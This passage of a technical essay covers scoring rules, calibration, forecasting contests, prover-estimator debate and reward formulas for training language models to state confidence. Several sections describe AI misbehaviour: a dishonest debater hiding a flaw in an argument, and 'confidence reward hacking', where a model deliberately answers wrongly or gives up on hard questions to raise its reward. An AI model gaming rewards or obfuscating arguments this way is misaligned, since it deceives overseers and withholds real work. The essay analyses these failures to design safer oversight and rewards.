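But the incentive is weak. For 1,000 statements with probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, an honest forecaster expects an error of about 0.00024, and one who always reports 0.5 expects 0.00025. Their expected Brier losses are 0.241 and 0.250. The ratio is the same, but the difference in Brier loss is a thousand times larger and does not shrink as the payer adds questions.

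Questions with several possible answers need a further correction if the forecaster names one answer and states a confidence in it. Suppose the four possible answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.26, 0.12 and 0.12. Naming the most likely answer with confidence 0.5 contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the noise, while naming the second most likely with confidence 0.26 contributes 0.26 × 0.74, or about 0.19, so the forecaster looks better by giving the worse answer. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, fix this by adding a small penalty for wrong answers. On the same scale, the two choices then contribute 0.75 and 0.93.

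Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that when the payer reveals answers along the way, no measure can be perfectly truthful if it goes to zero for calibrated forecasters and not for miscalibrated ones. Suppose a forecaster is given ten coin-toss statements followed by ten that the forecaster knows are true. Once in 1,024 times, all ten coin-toss statements are false, so none of the statements honestly reported at 0.5 is true. If the forecaster also reports 0.5 for the ten known truths, the record looks perfect, because half of the twenty statements are true. This argument covers measures that ignore the order of the questions, and Gokul and colleagues extend it to measures that depend on it.

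A calibration measure can be approximately truthful. Haghtalab and colleagues compute the smooth calibration error on a random subset of the questions, so the forecaster doesn't know which past errors to offset. Honest reports then come within a constant factor of the lowest achievable error. Gokul and colleagues subtract an allowance for sampling noise and add a small multiple of the Brier loss, which brings that factor extremely close to 1 when there are many questions. For most payers, it seems simpler to pay the Brier reward or the logarithmic score and use calibration error only as a diagnostic.

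### One prize for the best score

The earlier example of ten forecasters competing for one prize depended on a tie. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows that a single prize also rewards exaggeration when the forecasters' beliefs differ. Suppose Ann believes a statement has probability 0.8, and Bob believes 0.9. If both report honestly, Ann wins only if the statement is false, which she thinks has a 20% chance. Reporting 0.95 instead raises her estimated chance of winning to 80%, because she then wins if the statement is true.

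Some contestants do this. Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, runs one on an American college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who built the winning entry in 2017, said he modelled the other contestants' likely submissions as well as the games, and searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest can give forecasters a strict incentive for honesty only if it picks the winner partly at random. In a contest without randomness, once the other reports are fixed, the combination of answers determines whether a forecaster's report wins. There are finitely many combinations of answers but infinitely many possible reports, so some different reports must win in exactly the same cases.

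They propose a lottery instead. With n contestants and scores between 0 and 1, each contestant's chance of winning is

(1 + own score − average score of the others)/n.

These chances always add up to 1, and each contestant's chance rises as their own proper score rises. Under the Brier reward, Ann expects a 50.5% chance of beating Bob if she reports 0.8 and 49.4% if she reports 0.95.

With a lottery on a single question, honest reporting is the best strategy, but the better forecaster's chance of winning is only slightly above one half. For many questions, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate lottery on each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches 1 as the number of questions grows, but slowly. If the probability is always 0.8, and Ann reports 0.8 while Bob reports 0.9, Ann's expected lead in lotteries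 won reaches two standard errors only after about 40,000 questions, compared with 256 if their Brier losses are compared directly. Honesty is also strictly best only if learning one answer wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others, which is often false for related mathematical statements.

### Reports that a limited observer cannot tell from the answers

Calibration compares reports with answers only within groups that share a report. A more demanding test can also look at the questions. In 2021 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced a standard of this kind called outcome indistinguishability. Imagine replacing each true answer with the toss of a biased coin that comes up "true" with the reported probability. An observer sees a question, the report and an answer, and has to tell whether the answer is real or came from the coin. The reports are indistinguishable from the answers,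 for a given set of tests, if every test f satisfies

|E[f(question, real answer, report)] − E[f(question, simulated answer, report)]| < δ.

Ordinary calibration corresponds to tests that don't depend on the question. One such test outputs 1 if the report is 0.8 and the answer is "true", and 0 otherwise. Over the 1,000 statements, it averages 0.35 on the real answers and 0.40 on the simulated ones.

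The forecaster who divides odd numbers near one million by 3 and 5, and reports "prime" with probability 0.271 whenever neither divides the number, is calibrated. But an observer who can also divide by 7 will notice that no multiple of 7 in this range is prime, while the coin comes up "prime" for 27% of the multiples of 7 that 3 and 5 don't divide. These multiples make up 8/105 of all the odd numbers, so the reports pass only if δ is above 0.02. An observer who can divide only by 3 and 5 can't tell the coin's answers from the real ones. Kosoy's optimal estimators meet a similar standard, but they are compared with fast programs as rival estimators instead of being tested by them.

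A forecaster can meet the standard without being able to work out the answers. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) starts with a report of 1/2 on every question. If a test can distinguish the reports from the answers, the procedure shifts the reports slightly in the direction that makes the test less effective, then repeats with any other test that still works. The paper proves that for yes-or-no questions this ends after a number of corrections proportional to 1/δ², however hard the questions are. The forecaster only has to apply the stored corrections to produce a report. But finding those corrections requires the true answers, so the proof shows that a good forecaster of moderate size exists without giving a practical way to build one.

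### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this result to design a debate between two AI systems. A human judge who can check only small claims rewards correct answers to large ones. In earlier designs, one system splits a claim into subclaims and the other picks one to challenge. This fails when the challenger can detect that the argument has a flaw but can't locate it.

A dishonest system claims that a large number is prime when it is really the product of two secret primes. The system divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. A fast test shows that the number is composite, so the challenger knows that one of the ten subclaims is false, but would have to factor the number to find out which one.

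In prover-estimator debate, the challenger only has to give probabilities. The prover answers the question and splits claims into subclaims, and the estimator states how likely each claim is to be true. The debate has d levels of subclaims, with q subclaims at each split. The stakes depend on a number ρ (explained below), and they grow by a factor of ρ from one level to the next:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability for "yes". The protocol draws a random answer with that probability. If it matches the prover's, the prover earns 1/ρ^(d+1).
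2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. The protocol draws one combination and works out whether the current claim would then be true (1) or false (0).
4. The protocol subtracts the estimator's earlier probability from this 1 or 0. The prover earns the difference times the stake after saying "too low", loses it after saying "too high", and gets nothing after saying "about right".
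5. The prover picks one subclaim and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it. At the bottom level, where the stake is 1, a human judgment replaces the random draw.

The estimator loses whatever the prover earns. If the estimator gives a claim a probability of 0.9 but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 0.6, a prover who says "too high" earns 0.3 times the stake on average. The prover is like a trader who bets against a logical inductor's prices.

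In the factoring example, the estimator can give each of the ten subclaims a probability of 0.9 and specify that exactly one is false. Together, these imply that the number is certainly composite, as the estimator originally reported. A prover who can't factor the number can only guess a range. If the prover then says "too low", they gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 once, for an average of zero.

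### What the theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove one guarantee for the prover and one for the estimator. On all but a small share of questions, an honest prover can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, provided that the two conditions below hold on nearly all questions. And for any prover, some estimator limits the prover's average earnings to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small allowance η. A prover that answers 90% of questions correctly can therefore earn only about 90% of what a fully honest one earns. If the prover chooses a strategy first and the estimator responds as well as it can, the prover does best by answering nearly every question correctly.

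The honest prover's guarantee holds only if the prover can answer every subclaim that comes up and the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the main claim has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. Changing the majority would mean overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4.

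Long mathematical proofs are much less stable. In a proof with 100 correct and necessary steps, a dishonest estimator can give each step a probability of 0.99 and specify that exactly one is wrong. The proof then gets a probability of 0, yet the prover can't point to any step where the estimator is off by more than 0.01. Here ρ is 100, and with two levels of subclaims the honest prover's guaranteed reward falls to one millionth of the final stake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts of an argument and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. If an argument is unstable, the protocol may reject a true claim, but the limit on a dishonest prover's earnings still holds.

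An earlier preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities and had an error in its main theorem. The 2026 version instead uses the probability of each subclaim on its own.

The estimator also needs a lot of computation. The bound on its size is proportional to q × 2^(3q) × d²/η², times the length of the question. With ten subclaims per split (q = 10), q × 2^(3q) is about 10 billion. The bound also grows roughly like ρ^(2d), because the allowance η must be smaller than the honest prover's reward of 1/ρ^(d+1). The full argument has about q^d claims at the bottom, and for deep debates the bound is smaller than this number only if ρ² is less than q. An actual estimator might need far less than the bound, but nobody has proved that.

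Brown-Cohen and colleagues report no experiments. They recommend training the estimator several times for each update of the prover, and taking its probabilities from repeated samples or from a language model's next-word probabilities. They leave open whether such training would reach the strategies in the theorem and how often real arguments are stable. The theorem assumes that the human judgments at the bottom level are correct, so systematic human errors could lead both systems to the wrong answer.

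## Randomised reports and questions that depend on the forecaster

The checker in the #SAT protocol draws its test at random, and a payer can choose its audits at random. A forecaster can also randomise, by tossing a coin to choose which probability to report. This always worsens its expected score when the answer doesn't depend on the forecaster, but it can help when someone chooses the answers or the questions based on the forecaster's method.

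### The price of a random report

Suppose a forecaster believes a statement with probability 0.7 and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to report 0.6 or 0.8. If m is the average of the possible reports, the expected Brier loss for an answer y is

E[(q − y)²] = (m − y)² + Var(q).

The variance is 0.1² = 0.01, so the coin toss raises the expected loss from 0.21 to 0.22. The extra 0.01 is the same whether the statement is true or false. Under the logarithmic score, the same coin toss raises the expected loss by about 0.025.

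For any strictly proper rule, a forecaster who mixes several reports does worse on average than one who reports p every time. Each report other than p has a lower expected payment, and mixing only averages these payments. A separate question is whether a forecaster who mixes should switch to the average report m, which need not equal p. If the payment for each answer is concave in the report (its graph never bends upward), Jensen's inequality says that m pays at least as much as the mixture. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) shows when this holds, at least for smooth rules. Let w(q) = R″(q) measure how sharply the curve in Savage's construction bends. The payments are concave exactly when

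−1/q ≤ w′(q)/w(q) ≤ 1/(1 − q) for every q between 0 and 1.

The Brier reward passes because w is constant, and the logarithmic score passes because w′/w = 1/(1 − q) − 1/q. The spherical score fails. It equals the probability given to the correct answer divided by √(q² + (1 − q)²). If the statement is false, a report of 0.9 earns 0.110, while an even mixture of 0.8 and 1 earns 0.121 on average. Even so, *Composite Binary Losses* proves that the expected payment never falls as the report moves towards p, so the average report never has a lower expected payment than the worst report in the mixture.

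Randomised algorithms can still improve a report, because their random draws can reveal something about the fact being forecast. For example, a random odd number near one million is prime with probability 0.145. A standard randomised test draws a random base and uses it in a short calculation. Every prime passes, and a composite fails for at least three quarters of the bases. A forecaster who reports 0 after a failure and 0.404 after a pass has an expected Brier loss of at most 0.086, compared with 0.124 for reporting 0.145 every time. If two runs of some noisier method give 0.6 and 0.8, the forecaster should report the average, which lowers the expected loss by 0.01 compared with picking one at random.

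### An adversary that defeats every fixed rule

In 1985, David Oakes and Philip Dawid showed that no deterministic forecasting rule is calibrated on every sequence of answers. In Dawid's construction, an adversary makes each statement true exactly when the report is below 0.5. A deterministic rule computes each report from the earlier answers, so an adversary who knows the rule can compute the report before choosing the answer.

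Every statement with a report below 0.5 is then true, and every other statement is false. If a forecaster always reports 0.5, all the statements are false, and if they always report 0.49, all the statements are true. Each report is at least 0.5 away from the answer, and all statements with the same report have the same answer, so the expected calibration error is at least 0.5.

The argument relies on a sharp boundary at 0.5. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) considers a forecaster who reports 1/2 on the n-th question when n is odd and 1/2 − 1/n when n is even. The adversary's answers alternate between false and true. The forecaster looks calibrated if the payer pools all the reports near 0.5, because half of those statements are true, but looks as bad as before if the payer separates reports below 0.5 from the rest.

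*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) uses this gap to build a forecasting method. Before each report, a sceptic announces how much they will bet on "true" at every report the forecaster could make, with negative amounts being bets on "false". The bet must change continuously with the report. The forecaster chooses a report at which the bet is zero. If there is none, the sceptic bets on the same side at every report, and the forecaster reports 1 if that side is "true" and 0 if it is "false". The sceptic therefore never gains money, whatever the answers are. With suitable bets, this gives a deterministic forecaster that passes every continuous test of calibration. Against Dawid's adversary, its reports approach 0.5.

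### How a randomised forecaster escapes

The forecaster has to randomise to pass tests with sharp boundaries. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that a randomised forecaster can be calibrated on every sequence of answers. The adversary who chooses the answers may know the forecaster's method and all past reports, but must choose each answer before seeing the forecaster's current random draw. Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that journals repeatedly rejected the paper on the ground that the result could not be true, and that it appeared seven years after the technical report.

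Hart found a short proof in 1995. It measures expected calibration error on T questions, with N evenly spaced reports available:

1. Suppose the forecaster knew the adversary's strategy, including any probabilities it uses. The forecaster could work out the probability that the next statement is true and round it to the nearest available report. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the error.
2. The answers will also differ from their probabilities by chance. This adds at most ½√(N/T) on average, which is no more than 1/(2N) once T reaches N³. The total is then at most 1/N.
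3. The forecaster doesn't actually know the strategy. But the game has finitely many moves, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. If every randomised strategy of the adversary has a reply that keeps the expected error at or below 1/N, some single randomised strategy of the forecaster does so against all of them.

With ten possible reports, 1,000 questions are enough for an expected error of at most 0.1. Lowering that bound to 0.01 takes a hundred possible reports and a million questions.

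Explicit methods can produce the strategy, although the minimax theorem does not, and a simple one shows why randomising helps. For each possible report, the forecaster tracks the excess, which is the number of statements given that report that were true minus the number the report predicted. Suppose the excess is 6 at 0.4 and −3 at 0.5. The forecaster reports 0.4 with probability 1/3 and 0.5 with probability 2/3, so that the two excesses cancel on average (6 × 1/3 = 3 × 2/3). The sum of the squared excesses then rises by an expected 0.69 if the statement is true and 0.62 if it is false. If the forecaster reported 0.4 for certain, the adversary could add 7.56 by making the statement true. If it reported 0.5 for certain, the adversary could add 3.25 by making the statement false. The excess can't be negative at a report of 0 or positive at a report of 1, so unless some excess is exactly zero,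 there is always a pair of neighbouring reports where it changes from positive to negative. If some excess is zero, the forecaster can use that report.

The possible reports must become more finely spaced as the questions continue. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, proves that if neighbouring reports stay at least Δ apart, an adversary can keep the error at Δ/4 or more. The adversary makes a statement false whenever the forecaster is more likely than not to report above 0.5. If the forecaster rounds to the nearest 10%, the adversary can keep the error at 2.5 percentage points or more.

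### How fast the error can shrink

Researchers usually state the bounds for the total error, which is T times the expected calibration error. Foster and Vohra's method keeps this error to order T^(2/3), and for over two decades nobody improved on the exponent. *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) lowered it by a tiny, unspecified amount. Dai and Fishelson (2026) gave the first explicit improvement, T^0.66295, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*. Their proof, like the 2024 one, uses the minimax theorem and so gives no efficient method. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) provides a forecaster that runs in polynomial time with an exponent below 2/3, again by an unspecified amount.

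An adversary can force a total error of order √T by tossing fair coins. The best known lower bound is higher, of order T^0.54389, so the true exponent is between about 0.544 and 0.663. For a million questions, ignoring constant factors, these exponents correspond to average errors of about 0.002 and 0.0095. The classical exponent gives 0.01, so the recent improvement is mainly of theoretical interest.

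No gap remains between the upper and lower bounds for the smooth calibration error, which does not depend on sharp boundaries. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proves that an adversary can force a total error of order √T, and an earlier method achieves that rate.

### Passing the test without knowing anything

Foster and Vohra's forecaster needs no knowledge of the subject. It can be calibrated about rain without looking at the sky, or about far digits of pi without knowing what pi is. This casts doubt on calibration as a test of expertise, and more sophisticated tests of the same kind have the same problem.

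Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, considers any test that passes or fails a forecaster based on a finite record of reports and answers. The only requirement is that someone who reports the true probabilities should pass with high probability, say 95%. Sandroni proves that a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the subject can pass with probability at least 95% on every sequence of answers. The proof follows Hart's pattern. If the forecaster knew the source of the answers, they could pass by reporting that source's probabilities, and a minimax theorem turns these separate replies into one strategy. Keeping the test secret doesn't help much, because a secret test amounts to a random mixture of known ones, as Foster and Vohra (2011) point out in *Calibration*.

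There are tests that an ignorant forecaster cannot pass. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that such a test must also use what the forecaster would predict after seeing answers that have not come up yet, so a payer who collects only one report at a time can't run it.

The usual reply is that a payer should compare forecasters by their scores. Foster and Hart (2023) illustrate this with rain that falls every other day. A forecaster who alternates between 100% and 0% and one who always says 50% are both calibrated, but their average Brier losses are 0 and 0.25. Foster and Vohra's 2011 survey has a similar sequence in which a third forecaster alternates between 0.9 and 0.1. That forecaster is miscalibrated but has a loss of only 0.01, compared with 0.25 for the calibrated forecaster who always reports 0.5.

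Sandroni's theorem doesn't rule out such comparisons, because it doesn't apply to them. A score is evidence of expertise only when compared with other forecasters' scores on the same questions. For example, a payer who failed everyone with an average loss above 0.1 would fail a forecaster who reports the true probabilities of fair coin tosses.

Those other forecasters must not be able to copy. Foster and Hart's method, calibeating, uses an expert's reports to get a Brier loss no higher than the expert's refinement loss in the long run. In its simplest form, whenever the expert says 80%, the copier reports the fraction of the expert's earlier 80% statements that were true. The copier can therefore get a lower Brier loss than a miscalibrated expert without knowing anything about the subject. A payer who wants to reward resolution should collect sealed reports.

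Calibration without expertise still has some value. *Proper Calibeating* proves that if a forecaster's calibration error goes to zero under the Brier loss, it also goes to zero under every other bounded proper rule. So people who act on the reports as if they were true probabilities could not, in the long run, have done better by consistently responding to a particular report with a different action. Comparisons of resolution, however, can depend on the rule, since one of two perfectly calibrated forecasters can have the lower refinement loss under the Brier rule and the higher one under the spherical rule.

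An ignorant forecaster also has more difficulty passing calibration tests when the questions are mathematical. The 2011 survey describes a stronger result, in which a randomised forecaster is calibrated on every subsequence of questions that a computer program can pick out. For the sequence "is n prime?", one such program picks out exactly the primes. Every statement in that subsequence is true, so the forecaster has to report nearly 1 for almost all of them in the long run. By the same reasoning, it has to report nearly 0 for almost all composites, so a forecaster that passes both tests has in effect learned to recognise primes.

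### Sentences about the forecaster's own report

The digits of pi don't depend on anyone's report, so a forecaster asked about them gains nothing by randomising. The exception is a mathematical sentence that refers to the forecaster. For any forecasting program, Gödel's method of self-reference gives a sentence that is true exactly when the program's report for that sentence is below 0.5. The sentence is determinate, since running the program settles it, and it follows Dawid's rule.

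No deterministic report for this sentence can be honest. Reporting 0.3 makes the sentence true, and reporting 0.6 makes it false. The Brier loss is lowest at 0.5, where it is 0.25, but anyone who knows the report is 0.5 also knows that the sentence is false.

In a logical inductor, whose prices no fast trader can exploit, the prices of such sentences approach the threshold they mention. Suppose the n-th sentence says that its own price on day n is below 50 cents. If the price is 40 cents, the sentence is true, and a trader gains 60 cents by buying a share. If the price is 60 cents, the sentence is false, and a trader gains 60 cents by selling one. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price must therefore approach 50 cents. If the threshold is 80 cents instead, the price approaches 80 cents.

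A trader could still profit if it could buy whenever the price is slightly below 50 cents and sell otherwise. The logical induction criterion excludes such traders by requiring orders to change continuously with the price. Vovk and colleagues use the same restriction against Dawid's adversary. Since the logical inductor is calibrated in the sense described earlier, the share of true sentences keeps returning close to 50%, even though the truth of each one depends on a digit of the price too fine for the traders to use.

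A randomised forecaster can also avoid the problem if the sentence is about the number it actually draws. If it reports 0.49 half the time and 0.51 half the time, the sentence is true with probability 1/2, and both reports are within 0.01 of that. But this works only before the draw, because anyone who sees the draw knows whether the sentence is true.

### When the report changes the answer

Reports can also influence answers less directly. Suppose the statement is "someone will have proved this conjecture by December", and the payer publishes the report. A high report encourages mathematicians to try, so the chance of a proof is 0.3 + 0.5q. A report of 0.6 is self-consistent, because it leads to a chance of 0.6. The expected Brier loss for a report of q, with f = 0.3 + 0.5q, is

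f(1 − q)² + (1 − f)q² = 0.3 − 0.1q.

The expected loss falls steadily as q rises. It is 0.24 for the self-consistent report but only 0.20 for claiming certainty, even though the chance of a proof is then 0.8. The logarithmic score rules out claiming certainty, but the best report under it is still about 0.82, which makes the chance of a proof 0.71.

Strict propriety assumes that the probability p does not depend on the report q. The expected Brier loss is then p(1 − p) + (q − p)², and the forecaster can affect only the second term. If the report influences p, the forecaster can also reduce the first term by making the answer more predictable. A small shift away from the self-consistent report raises the second term in proportion to the square of the shift but can lower the first in proportion to the shift itself, so some shift nearly always reduces the expected loss.

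No other choice of rule solves the problem in general. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations where exactly one report is self-consistent but the forecaster does better by giving a different one. For smooth rules, and under fairly mild assumptions about how reports influence answers, the best report is almost never self-consistent. The simplest remedy is to keep the report secret until the question is settled, but this doesn't help if the payer needs to act on the report before then.

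### Benchmarks that keep only the failures

A payer who knows the answers and the forecaster's method can also produce Dawid's sequence from fixed facts, without any self-reference. The payer asks only about true statements to which the forecaster assigns a probability below 0.5 and false ones to which the forecaster assigns 0.5 or more. Some tests of language models use a milder form of this selection, without any intent to trick the model.

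*Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of academic fields. Its organisers tried to remove every question that existing models could answer correctly, and *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) acknowledges that the low scores are "partially by design". It also asks models for a stated confidence, the probability a model gives that its answer is correct. All the models tested had a high calibration error, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) puts above 70% for most models. *Humanity's Last Exam* takes this as evidence that models fail to recognise when a question exceeds their abilities.

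Filtering alone can produce errors of that kind. A perfectly calibrated model that answers 500 questions with 90% confidence and another 500 with 50% confidence would get 50 of the first group and 250 of the second wrong. If a benchmark keeps only those 300 questions and reuses the same answers, the model's accuracy is zero and its average confidence is 57%. HLE uses the root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Here it would be 59%.

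The effect is weaker for models that took no part in the filtering, but it persists if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a newer model is right on 90% of all questions to which it assigns 0.9, but on only half of those that the older model got wrong. On the filtered set, the answers to which it assigns 0.9 are then right half the time. A model also gets some questions right that it previously got wrong, because its answers vary between attempts.

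Filtering also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. If 20 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys and a model answers 90% of the questions correctly, about 98 questions with correct keys remain after filtering. Nearly all 20 with wrong keys also remain, because correct answers to them are marked wrong. The share of wrong keys rises from 2% to about 17%, and a model can appear overconfident on these questions when it gives correct answers with high confidence. *HLE-Verified* (2026) revised faulty questions and measured the calibration error of eight newer models on both the original and corrected versions. Correcting the keys removes this second source of apparent overconfidence but not the selection effect, because the corrected questions are still ones that earlier models failed.

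The high errors on HLE may still partly reflect real miscalibration. A calibrated model that knew how the organisers chose the questions would lower its confidence, just as a forecaster should change its report when the payer picks primes half the time. A model without this information can be calibrated on ordinary questions and still look badly overconfident on these, so the HLE figures cannot distinguish miscalibration from the effect of question selection.

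Reweighting the questions afterwards can't fix the calibration figure, because questions that the models answered correctly had almost no chance of staying in the set. Organisers could instead keep a random 5% of the questions that models get right and count each one twenty times when measuring calibration. A payer needs the same correction when it audits some reports more often than others.

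## Reward formulas for language models that state their confidence

Developers now rely largely on reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. The model writes several attempts at the same question, and a formula gives each attempt a reward. The training then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If 8 of 32 attempts earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the model becomes more likely to write something like those 8. After many questions, it tends to produce whatever the formula rewards most. In this limited sense, one can treat the model as a forecaster rewarded by the formula and ask which output has the highest expected reward.

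### Rewarding correctness alone

The usual formula gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model also states a confidence, the reward does not depend on it, so 5% and 95% receive the same reward for the same answer. As a scoring rule for the confidence, the formula is therefore proper but not strictly proper.

The formula also encourages guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that it gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" the same reward as a mistake. A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected reward than "I don't know".

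The obvious remedy is to score the confidence with a strictly proper rule. Whether this works depends on what the model is rating.

### Judging a statement and rating an answer

In one kind of task, the evaluator supplies a statement, such as "999,983 is prime", and the model reports a probability that it is true. Nothing the model writes can change whether the number is prime, so an honest report earns the highest expected reward under any strictly proper rule.

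In the other kind, the model answers an open question, such as "What is the largest prime factor of this number?", and states its confidence in the answer. Now y is 1 if the model's answer is correct, so the model affects y by choosing what to answer. Strict propriety still makes honest confidence best for any particular answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the best answer earns the highest expected reward.

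Take the Brier loss with a minus sign as the reward, −(q − y)². If an answer has probability p of being correct, the best confidence is p, and the expected reward is then −p(1 − p). A model that could be right 30% of the time expects −0.21. If it writes an answer that is certainly wrong and gives it a confidence of 0, it earns 0. (Adding 1 to every reward, as the Brier reward does, changes these figures to 0.79 and 1 and doesn't help.)

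Like some of the calibration measures described earlier, the formula can also give a higher expected reward to the worse of two serious answers. If one candidate has a 60% chance of being correct and another has a 30% chance, their expected rewards are −0.24 and −0.21 respectively. Even a model that could be right 90% of the time would do better with nonsense, because its expected reward for a serious answer is −0.09 and the reward for nonsense is 0.

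Confidence reward hacking is deliberately giving a wrong answer with low confidence because the formula gives it a higher reward. Damani and colleagues warn about it when discussing two earlier training methods that rewarded only the confidence, one using the Brier loss and the other a clipped logarithmic score.

### Adding a reward for correctness

Damani and colleagues keep the Brier loss and add 1 when the answer is correct. They call the method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

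y − (q − y)²,

which is 2q − q² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The best confidence is again p, and the expected reward is p², which rises with p. The model that could be right 30% of the time now has an expected reward of 0.09 for trying, compared with 0 for deliberate nonsense. Of the two candidates from before, the better answer has an expected reward of 0.36 and the other 0.09. Damani and colleagues prove that the best confidence for any answer is its probability of being correct, and that among answers with honest confidences, the one most likely to be correct has the highest expected reward.

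Any one answer to a mathematical question is either right or wrong, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. So p is again the share of correct answers among questions that the model cannot tell apart. Suppose the model answers 30% of such questions correctly. If it states a confidence of 0.9 every time, its reward is 0.99 for each correct answer and −0.81 for each wrong one, an average of −0.27. If it states 0.3, the rewards are 0.51 and −0.09, an average of 0.09, so training shifts its stated confidence towards 0.3.

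RLCR also changes how much the model gains from getting better at a question. Raising the chance of answering correctly from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the expected reward under the correctness reward, but only 0.0075 under RLCR. Going from 90% to 95% adds 0.05 under the correctness reward and 0.0925 under RLCR. RLCR still rewards improvement on very hard questions, but only weakly, which might slow learning on the questions where a model has most to learn.

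### How much weight the confidence score can have

A payer who cares a lot about calibration might want to multiply the Brier loss by some number k:

y − k(q − y)².

If a model honestly reports its probability p of being correct, its expected reward is p − kp(1 − p). Its slope in p is 1 − k + 2kp, which is lowest at p = 0, where it equals 1 − k. If the weight k is at most 1, the slope is never negative, so a better chance of being correct never lowers the expected reward. If k is above 1, the slope is negative near p = 0, and a better chance of being correct lowers the expected reward there. RLCR's weight, k = 1, is therefore the largest that avoids this.

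The table shows the expected reward for a serious answer with honest confidence. Under all four formulas, deliberate nonsense with a confidence of 0 earns 0.

| Chance p of a correct answer | Brier loss alone | RLCR (k = 1) | Double weight (k = 2) | 1 for correctness plus logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
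| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With k = 2, a nonsense answer gets a higher expected reward than a real attempt whenever the model's chance of being right is below 50%. The model therefore keeps answering the easy questions but stops trying on the hard ones. A developer who looks only at average accuracy could miss this if accuracy on the easy questions is rising.

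The slope alone doesn't show which questions the model would give up on. For k = 2, the slope turns positive at p = 0.25, so a model with a 40% chance of being correct would gain from a slight improvement, but it would gain more by giving up. For any k above 1, trying earns a higher reward than giving up with a nonsense answer only when p is above (k − 1)/k. With k = 1.1, the model would give up only on questions where its chance of being correct is below about 9%.

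A weight below 1 is also safe. With k = 0.5, the expected reward is 0.5p + 0.5p², so raising p from 5% to 10% adds about 0.029, nearly four times as much as under RLCR. However, misstating the confidence lowers the expected reward by only half as much.

If the formula adds the logarithmic score with any positive weight k, it can reward a model for answering wrongly on purpose. A correct answer with stated confidence q receives 1 + k ln q, and a wrong one receives k ln(1 − q). As q approaches 0, the first falls without limit and the second approaches 0. A model that reports a tiny chance of being correct therefore risks an enormous loss if it happens to be right, and it can avoid that risk by giving an answer it knows is wrong. With k = 1, nonsense has a higher expected reward than a real attempt whenever the model's chance of being correct is below about 65%. Raising the bonus for correctness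 shrinks this range, but no finite bonus eliminates it.

In practice, setting a minimum confidence above 0 easily avoids this problem. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, let models choose among 101 confidence levels, the lowest of which counts as 1/202. With k = 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, a correct answer at that level earns exactly 0 and a wrong one slightly less than 0, so the model has no reason to be wrong on purpose. They trace this kind of truncated logarithmic score to a 1966 paper by Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill.

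### Which formulas are safe

Tan and colleagues go on to describe all the smooth formulas that cannot be hacked in this way. Let f(q) be the reward for a correct answer given with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. They want honest confidence to maximize the expected reward, and they want the resulting maximum never to fall as the model's chance of being correct rises. They prove that a formula has both properties exactly when it meets three conditions:

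1. There is a function h such that f′(q) = (q − 1)h(q) and g′(q) = q × h(q). In words, as the stated confidence rises, the rewards for correct and wrong answers change in opposite directions, in the ratio 1 − q to q.
2. h(q) ≤ 0 for every q between 0 and 1, so higher confidence never lowers the reward for a correct answer and never raises the reward for a wrong one.
3. f(0) ≥ g(0). At a confidence of (almost) 0, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

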